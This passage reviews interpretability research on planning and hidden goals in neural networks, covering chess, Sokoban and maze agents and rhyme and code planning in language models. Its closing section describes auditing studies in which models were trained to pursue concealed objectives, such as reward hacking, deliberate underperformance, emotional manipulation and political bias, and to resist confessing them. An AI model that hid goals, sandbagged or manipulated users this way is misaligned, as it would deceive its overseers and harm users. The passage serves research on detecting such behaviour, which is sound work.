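Sokoban is a single-player puzzle, and the network's grid of numbers matches the board. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, is a harder case. It normally uses an explicit search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network alone. The policy network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. It takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. Even without search, it has a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

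Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a best line of at least three moves, counting both players'. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of the network did not, since these were most likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 before choosing the knight move.

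They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of 61 other squares averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

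Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Attention heads pass information between squares by assigning a weight to each pair of squares. Setting this head's weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting its other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Some other heads link squares according to how pieces move, including 22 that link squares a knight's move apart. These heads appear to help work out what a piece could do after a future move.

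A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela finds a single best line. The patching results are stronger evidence, because they show that activations on the squares of later moves affect the choice of an earlier move. With patching alone, though, the activations on h4 might represent only that h4 is an important square, which a good player could notice without working out the line. The probe and the attention heads make this less likely, since they link the square to particular moves.

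The result applies to a selected set of puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, mostly because the first player sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and a network could follow one good line without comparing several.

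Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer and alternative sequences of moves. He reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence. How it does so depends heavily on the position.

A network's look-ahead also may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela ends up giving the correct move little probability, to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally and is then overridden. The paper's answer is in its subtitle, *Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. If that is right, wrong moves, like right ones, are poor evidence of whether a network looked ahead.

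IRL could recover some of Leela's goals from its moves. For example, the knight sacrifice is evidence that Leela does not simply maximise the value of its pieces after each move. But, as in the corridor, a player that looks only one move ahead could make the same sacrifice if it had a better scoring rule. The internal experiments show causal look-ahead, but not where Leela represents winning as a goal or how it scores one line against another.

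### Looking for the goal itself

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found something like a goal in the Sokoban network. They argue that the path channels also act as a learned value function, because targets strengthen a path, walls weaken it, and the network selects the strongest path. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained model that itself optimises for an objective.

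They also argue that the network's objective differs slightly from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. To show this, they built a level with two routes for a box, one of 7 squares and one of 13. Under the training reward, the longer route loses at least 0.6 more. They set the network's activations so that each route was complete except for two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

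In ordinary play, the network usually chooses short routes because they take less time to complete. An IRL algorithm would therefore infer a penalty for each step, which matches the training reward and predicts the agent's usual choices well. But the path channels do not seem to represent length at all, so the fitted reward would be a poor description of how the network chooses.

The experiment shows that the network can prefer short routes without calculating their length. It is weaker evidence that the network has a goal it uses to evaluate plans. The experiment used one specially designed level and an artificial starting state, and the same activations serve as both the route and its score. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, by some of the same researchers, had looked for explicit comparisons of the values of complete or partial plans and tentatively concluded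 that there were none. The later discovery of competing routes and backtracking makes that conclusion less certain. Whether such competition counts as evaluation depends on how explicit the comparison has to be.

Other attempts to find a goal in this network were less successful. One probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the network's estimate of its future reward. But the probe could have done so by counting the squares on the agent's planned path, since each step carries a fixed penalty. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers found no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans.

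A probe for which target the agent would fill next had an F1 of only 0.54, and edits based on it worked in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% under the more generous count. The network may not represent its next target in this form. The edits may also have failed because they changed one square while the rest of the board still contained the old plan, as the researchers suggest for some of their failures. A better test might be to add a false target to the eight channels that mainly mark the locations of targets. If the network then built a route to it, that would show that the network uses those channels to determine where its plans end.

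*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports a similar experiment on the network that heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the top-right corner, where the cheese was during training, in others. Some of the network's channels track where the cheese is. The experimenters could redirect the network by editing these channels, either by hand or by copying in their activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

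The control was incomplete. In most of the examples where the copied activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the network headed for the old top-right corner instead. One explanation is that the network represents the corner separately, so editing the cheese channels does not change its tendency to go there. Another is that the copied activations conflicted with other information about the maze and had little effect. Editing the cheese and corner representations separately, and then together, would help distinguish these explanations.

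A successful edit of the cheese channels shows that the network uses the cheese's location to choose its moves. Mouse B never plans but would also respond to such an edit, so the response is not evidence that the network plans a route. The edit may also leave the network's goal unchanged, just as a person told that the cheese is in another room goes somewhere else but still wants cheese. To change the goal, an experimenter would have to make the network pursue something else without changing its information about the cheese.

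IRL could have revealed much of what the edits revealed about this network. If an observer recorded its moves in many mazes with the cheese in different places, a reward with separate terms for the cheese and the top-right corner would probably fit the moves better than either term alone. The observer could then predict that the network would sometimes ignore the cheese, but could not tell from the moves which channels to edit, or whether an edit could weaken one tendency without affecting the other.

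## Planning inside language models

Researchers can calculate the best solution to a Sokoban level and compare it with what a network represents, but a sentence has no single best continuation. Most experiments on language models therefore use text in which a later word restricts the words before it, such as a rhyme or a noun that determines its article.

### Why "an" can be evidence of a plan

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning latently only if a single internal representation has two effects. It must cause the model to produce a specific word or concept later than the next token, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to that word or concept, which they call backward planning.

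The first condition alone would count some cases that aren't planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so Austin plays no part in choosing it. Being able to decode future words is even weaker evidence of planning. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, the later numbers are completely predictable and a probe could probably decode them, but counting requires no plan.

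Their main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". English uses "a" much more often than "an", so a model that ignored the next noun would be right most often if it always wrote "a". To write "an" here and "a" before "biologist", a model needs information about a word it has not yet written.

The experiment covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models still wrote "a" every time, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and only the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

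Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find out how the models chose. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a few active features to predict the output of one part of each layer from that part's input. This let them trace which features activated which others. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active on the word "is" and strengthened features that promote "an".

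Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely in sentences where it was correct. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in sentences that a model had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, as expected if "a" is the default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve the models' choices.

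There is good evidence of planning here, but only one word ahead, the shortest distance that the definition allows. The interventions had much less effect when the experimenters froze all the other features so that only direct effects remained, which is evidence against the explanation that the "accountant" features simply promote "an" directly. Another explanation without planning is that the model might process "an accountant" as one long word. That is harder to believe of "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb and the largest model also succeeded.

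### A rhyme chosen at the line break

A couplet can reveal planning over a longer distance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme at the end, or picked the rhyme first and written towards it.

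The researchers traced "rabbit" back through a set of 30 million transcoder features. Important features were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for rhymes, which activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit".

They then intervened on these features in several ways.

- Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit".
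- Suppressing both candidates and adding a "green" feature from another poem changed the final word, but only if the experimenters did this at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
- In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage. The line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

Injecting a different final word also changed the words before it. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" features also strengthened features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like" several words before the rhyme. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

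The 70% figure measures how often the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The couplet therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does.

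### The same task in other models

Most other models tested on couplets show less sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines to complete. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seems to find the rhyme only as it nears the end of the second line. Features that mark the end of a line of verse then become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, from which it copies features for the sound it has to match.

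To test for forward planning, the experimenters intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influence a word many tokens later.

The experimenters tested for backward planning by checking whether the earlier words of the new line led up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the line written under steering and the model's original line, then had the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often when finishing that line, but it did so about equally often with both.

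The models showed hints of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had an active feature for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". When the experimenters boosted such features while the models continued simple stories, the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word. But only a few continuations contained the word, led up to it and made sense.

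*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), reports a test of the carrot line on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers found no sign of a plan. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab it".

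A model can also carry information about the coming rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish places where a probe can read the rhyme from places where changing the activations changes the rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyming word clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

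They then used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the success rates for the two largest models in each family with every layer patched at once.

| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
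|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Patching the last word of the first line changes which word the model has to rhyme with, so success there is not evidence of planning. Patching the line break is more informative, and only the largest Gemma model uses the rhyme information there. The others still rely on the last word of the first line, although a probe can read the rhyme at the line break in several of them. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Gemma.

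In the Gemma model, five attention heads carry most of this information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what those heads transferred produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for patching everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

These figures come from only five pairs of lines, and the success rate in the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui measured only how the line ended. The activations at the line break could specify a sound to match rather than a particular word, and the experiment doesn't show that the words leading up to the rhyme prepare for it. The experiment is therefore evidence of forward planning but not of backward planning.

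### Planning and improvising in code

Computer programs also contain words that depend on later ones. To look for plans in Gemma-2-2B's solutions to short Python problems, Nainani and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features against two criteria. First, the feature must promote a token the model will write later. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If a feature promotes the later token but affects it only immediately before the model writes it, the model counts as improvising.

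In one problem, the model had to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from 0, so the code needs a "1" to select that item. Features promoting "1" were already active when the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting instruction. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The model evidently wrote the comma because of what it was going to write after it.

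The researchers applied the criteria to 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. The results were clear for 24, with planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. Other cases were ambiguous, for instance because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppressing the features produced nonsense.

The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, there would have been about a 1% chance that all six were planned problems. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance, but the planned problems may have been harder.

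In some failures, the base model had two competing plans. When it tried to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), features promoted both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. A reward fitted to the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models would favour the correct formula, but it would not show that the base model already had features promoting it.

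The same problem exposes a weakness in the criteria. The earliest supposed planning feature for the "2" is active on the word "find" in the prompt. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on "find" cannot depend on later words, including the name of the number to be found. That feature therefore can't be a plan for this particular formula, although features on later words might be.

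The second criterion is also less strict than backward planning. It requires the words in between to change when the experimenters suppress the feature, but it doesn't require those words to lead up to the planned word. This may partly explain why Nainani and colleagues find planning in a 2-billion-parameter model while Hanna and Ameisen find little in Qwen-3 models of that size, though the tasks and model families also differ.

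### Reasoning about the next word

A model can carry out several hidden steps without planning beyond the next word. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

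The trace showed both a two-step route and a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

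In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the middle step. They ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer.

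This is latent reasoning but not latent planning, because "Texas" is a step towards the next word and not something the model will write later.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

The experiments described so far look for a particular planned word. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a model's processing of the prompt reveals about its later choices in general. The researchers trained small transformers, with the architecture of GPT-3 Small, on artificial tasks. A separate network compressed all the activations on the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and another did the same for the activations behind each later token. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

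How far ahead this information extended depended on the task. When the models continued strings that followed an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens after the first. In another task, the prompt listed the connections in a small network of points, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The information about later steps stayed high in this task. On paths of four points, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

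Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. The researchers asked whether a model that wrote one correct path also carried information about the other. The table compares this information with that about the decoy, using only the problems the model solved.

| Training | Path length | Information about the other correct path, relative to the decoy | Problems solved |
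|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 4 points | 7.60 times | 92% |
| Predict several tokens | 4 points | 6.29 times | 88% |
| Predict the next token | 6 points | 1.45 times | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6 points | 1.82 times | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, so the models carried extra information about the path they didn't choose. But a model could acquire this information while working out which points connect to the goal, without treating the second path as an option. Mutual information also has the same weakness as a probe. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 from a given starting number would have high mutual information at every distance, even if it didn't plan ahead.

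Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't claim that mutual information measures planning directly. A stronger test would suppress the model's representation of one path and check whether the model switched to the other, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from "rabbit" to "habit".

### Features that happen to be useful later

Language models might also seem to look ahead because the features that help them predict the next word happen to help predict later words too. Suppose a text begins "The goalkeeper". A feature for football would help a model predict "dived" as the next word, and it would also make "ball" more likely ten words later. A probe might detect the coming "ball" early on, even though the model had computed nothing specifically to predict that word.

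Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such features breadcrumbs and contrast them with pre-caching, in which a model computes something for use in later predictions even though it doesn't help the current one. Ordinary training can produce both, because a model processing one token draws on its activations for earlier tokens. An error at one token therefore also changes how the model learns to process the tokens before it.

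To separate the two explanations, they trained some models myopically, which blocked this influence on earlier tokens. A myopic model can still use earlier activations, but training never rewards it for preparing them for later tokens.

They first built a task in which preparation is essential. A model receives a stream of random numbers *x*, and at each step it must either repeat the current number or add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten. Calculating sin(10*x*) as each number arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but it makes later sums much easier. When sums made up 30% of the questions, ordinary two-layer transformers had an error of 0.003 and myopic ones had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary models calculated sin(10*x*) in advance. Breadcrumbs cannot explain this result, because the stored value has no immediate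 use.

In ordinary English, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore gained about 94% of the benefit of context without any training signal to prepare for later words. In the Pythia models, the disadvantage of myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters).

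Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe a third possible origin in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training teaches it to compute a feature where the feature is useful, it may compute the same feature elsewhere too. They measured the three influences in a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, using its representation of squares that didn't affect the next legal move. Weight sharing had a clear influence (a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.9), and pre-caching had a smaller one (0.6 to 3.1). The direct influence of the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero. So a feature that doesn't help predict the next word did not necessarily develop to help predict later ones.

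These explanations concern how training produces a feature, while the two-part test concerns what the feature does in the finished model. The "accountant" feature could be a breadcrumb, because it helps predict the next word, "an", but it helps only because it represents the word after that. Even a model that training rewarded only for its next word could therefore learn to look ahead. The interventions on "an" and on "there is 1 dog left" are evidence that the model uses information about the later word to choose the earlier one, rather than merely carrying it.

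The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku also counts against the idea that the planning features are a passive by-product. The injected word usually came at the end of the line, where the rhyme belongs, and the model adjusted the words before it. A general feature for the topic of rabbits might instead make the word "rabbit" appear anywhere in the line. The experiment doesn't show how the model came to have these planning features. One way to find out would be to train a similar model myopically and repeat the experiment.

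The evidence from probes or mutual information still does not establish planning, because breadcrumbs could produce all of it. Removing a feature and showing that a later word disappears is not enough either, because the feature may be a breadcrumb that the model uses when it reaches that word.

### What a planned rhyme shows about goals

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both completed the carrot couplet with a rhyme, so an observer could explain both lines with a reward for rhyming. Yet according to the internal experiments, Claude chose its rhyme before starting the line, while Gemma found one at the end. The difference is much like that between Mouse A, which searches for a route, and Mouse B, which considers only its next step.

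The planned word is also a poor candidate for a goal. It is the planned ending of one line of verse, and it doesn't explain why the model would end the line that way. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem simply to represent a word, in planning contexts and elsewhere. Finding a feature for "rabbit" on a line break shows what the model is about to write, but it doesn't show that the model values rabbits, or even rhyming.

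Claude was asked to write a rhyming couplet, but when the word "green" was injected, it wrote a second line that led up to "green" even though the first line ended in "light". In another example, it followed a first line ending in "Claude" with "who tried to be helpful and green". If the model checks its planned words against the aim of rhyming, the check didn't stop these. The injection may have overwhelmed such a check, so these examples are weak evidence that none exists. But they show that the model can write towards a word that doesn't serve the aim it was given.

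A lasting objective would have to influence many such choices, across sentences and situations. The methods in this section trace the causes of a particular word, but a hidden goal might never produce any single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing the causes of broader actions instead, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, but they note that little research has done this.

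They also suggest why models trained mainly to predict text might plan so little. During that training, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model does have to continue from what it wrote, which may create more pressure to plan. Such a model might plan a different word in every sentence of a conversation while pursuing one aim throughout. Tracing each word separately would then reveal the short plans but not the aim connecting them.

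## Checking an inferred goal against the model itself

A goal inferred from behaviour is a hypothesis, and one way to check it is to find a second kind of evidence about the same model. Researchers have compared a model's moves with its activations, planted hidden goals in models to see whether investigators can find them, and read what agents wrote while deciding what to do.

### A language model in a maze

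Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, grids drawn as text and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid before every move and wrote out some reasoning. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floor to mazes with a single route. Since the prompt states the goal, the experiment tests whether the model's behaviour is organised around that goal.

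The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. To look for fixed preferences, the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. Mouse C, which always heads for the top-right corner, would do badly on a rotated grid, so the result counts against that kind of habit. It can't rule out Mouse B, which only steps closer to the cheese, because rotating a grid preserves every distance.

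The mazes are more informative about Mouse B, since the only route through a maze often leads away from the goal. The model made optimal moves 66.6% of the time in the mazes. But a mouse that always stepped closer to the goal would also get many of those moves right, so the figure would be easier to interpret if compared with that mouse's score on the same mazes.

In other grids, the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In a third set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and the key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

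An IRL procedure with one feature for the goal and another for the key would probably fit these choices with a small reward for keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which described how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open one. A model that took this advice too literally would collect keys without valuing them. Deleting the advice, or drawing the key as a meaningless symbol, would help distinguish the two explanations.

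The 67.3% figure also depends on which route the model would have taken anyway. If it had no preference, 67.3% of about 100 runs would be well above chance. A model that tended to go right first might reach the same figure without being drawn to the key. Arghal and colleagues ran matching grids without the key and found that the two sets of routes overlapped only partly, but two runs on an identical grid would also differ somewhat. The model reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but with so few runs this gap could easily be chance.

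### Decoding the model's map

An agent may take a wrong turn because it is only weakly pursuing the goal or because it represents the maze incorrectly. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. The probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square and labelled that square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. Labelling every square produced a map.

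The labels were about 70% accurate. The map placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, though it often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. It was worse at showing walls.

Some of that accuracy may require no information from the model. In the example grids in the prompts, a wall runs around the whole edge. If that is true of every grid, the coordinates alone identify 24 of the 49 squares in a 7 by 7 grid as walls. The positions of the agent and the goal vary from grid to grid, so predicting them correctly is better evidence that the activations contain a map.

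A linear probe was only 39.1% accurate on 11 by 11 grids, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But their linear probe would have struggled with any encoding. It gives each label a score of the form

score = (weighted sum of activations) + *ax* + *by*

where *x* and *y* are the square's coordinates and each label has its own fixed *a* and *b*. On a given grid, the activations are the same for every square, so each score is a flat, tilted surface. Picking the highest of five such surfaces divides the grid into at most five convex regions, one for each label. No map of that kind can show scattered walls, however simply the model represents them.

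The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of its mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do without knowing its beliefs. Behaviour alone cannot solve this problem, but this comparison addresses it because a decoded map is an independent estimate of those beliefs.

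However, a mistake can look sensible on a map that didn't cause it. Suppose the goal is straight above the agent and the model goes right. This move looks sensible on any map that places the goal too far to the right. When the goal lies diagonally across open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so close to half of all mistakes would look sensible even on a map with the goal in a random direction. Interpreting the 57.9% requires a control that shifts the agent and the goal by errors of the same size, but in random directions.

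The true grid also predicts the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map does. On average, 86.9% of moves are optimal on the true grid. The published rates imply that on 7 by 7 grids, about 9% of moves were optimal only on the true grid and about 1% only on the decoded map. On 15 by 15 grids, each share was about 13%. So the decoded map may reflect how the model represents large grids, but on small grids most disagreements between the map and the true grid look like probe errors.

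The decoded map scored higher than the true grid once several candidate positions were allowed for the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as planning under uncertainty. But extra candidates let more moves count as optimal, so some increase was inevitable.

### Decoding the next moves

Another probe was trained to read up to ten future moves from the activations. It predicted all of them at once, so that it could not use one predicted move to guess the next.

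The best probe identified the next move 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The probe used these to identify all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Real routes are far from random, because an agent crossing a grid often keeps going in the same direction. Suppose the model repeats its previous move 65% of the time. A probe that decoded only the first move and predicted four repeats of it would get all five moves right with probability 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4%. Without such a comparison, the five-move result is not evidence of anything beyond the first move.

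Arghal and colleagues argue that the probe was not solving the maze itself. If it were, larger probes should have done better, but a two-layer probe beat a four-layer one on the activations from after the reasoning. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the researchers had only 3,000 training examples, and a larger probe can do worse by overfitting them.

The probe got only 66.5% of the moves right, even though the model assigns its chosen move a probability close to 1 by the end of its reasoning. Since the probe can miss this much, its failure to find longer plans is weak evidence that the model has none.

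The prompt for each move shows only the current grid, so anything the model computed earlier about its fifth move is gone by the time it chooses that move. Even a perfectly decoded sequence of moves would therefore not be a plan that the model stores and then carries out. A representation of later moves could still help the model choose its first move, as in the Sokoban networks, but a probe cannot show whether it does.

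### Why patching left the cause open

To find out whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues tried activation patching on 7 by 7 grids. They paired each grid with a copy in which the agent or the goal had moved, so that the two grids shared no optimal first move, and kept only pairs where the model chose well on both. They then copied activations from one run into the other at four places: all the grid's tokens, only the changed squares, the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning.

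Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts across three layers. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only when done at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, copying left the move unchanged all 144 times, so the procedure did not simply disrupt the model.

The model may still use its map despite the single-layer result. The same information may be present in many layers and tokens, so the model can use the other copies when one is altered. For example, if the experimenters change layer 15 at the end of the prompt, later tokens can still attend to the original grid.

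The successful patches don't show that the model uses its map either. Copying every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, which would change its next move whether it plans ahead or only steps closer to the goal. Copying every layer's activations just before the answer is almost the same as copying the answer.

An experiment between these extremes would change only the decoded position of the goal, in as many layers as necessary. If the model then headed for the false position, the experimenters would know that it uses the decoded representation. They could also alter the decoded third move and check whether the first move changed. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established such causal links.

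### Models with a planted secret

If someone has deliberately trained a hidden goal into a model, an inference about that goal can be checked against a known answer. In an auditing game, one group trains such a model and another group tries to find the goal without being told what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In another game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough, because a model that hides an ability can behave just like one that lacks it.

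Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the game as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy tries to make users emotionally attached to it, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Each behaviour appears in four versions, for a total of 56 models. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all the models to keep the behaviour secret. They collected prompts that made the models confess, rewrote the answers to remove the confession, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half the models, they also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, which made it harder to get those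 models to confess.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The table shows some of the 13 set-ups.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from many automatically written openings | 58.0% |
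| The model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| The model answers many prompts with its first words already chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Ordinary chat, the closest equivalent to an interview, worked well for behaviours that show up in most conversations, such as flattery. Making the model more honest backfired, because the altered models often claimed faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

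None of the tools searched the training data, but having a model continue raw text can have a similar effect, because the model may reproduce the kind of text it trained on. This tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter secrecy training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The difference matters for goals that emerge during reinforcement learning, because the training data may contain no document describing such a goal for the model to reproduce.

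Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a difference in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features for AI governance had led the investigator to ask about policy. Two of the prompting tools succeeded 15 times each.

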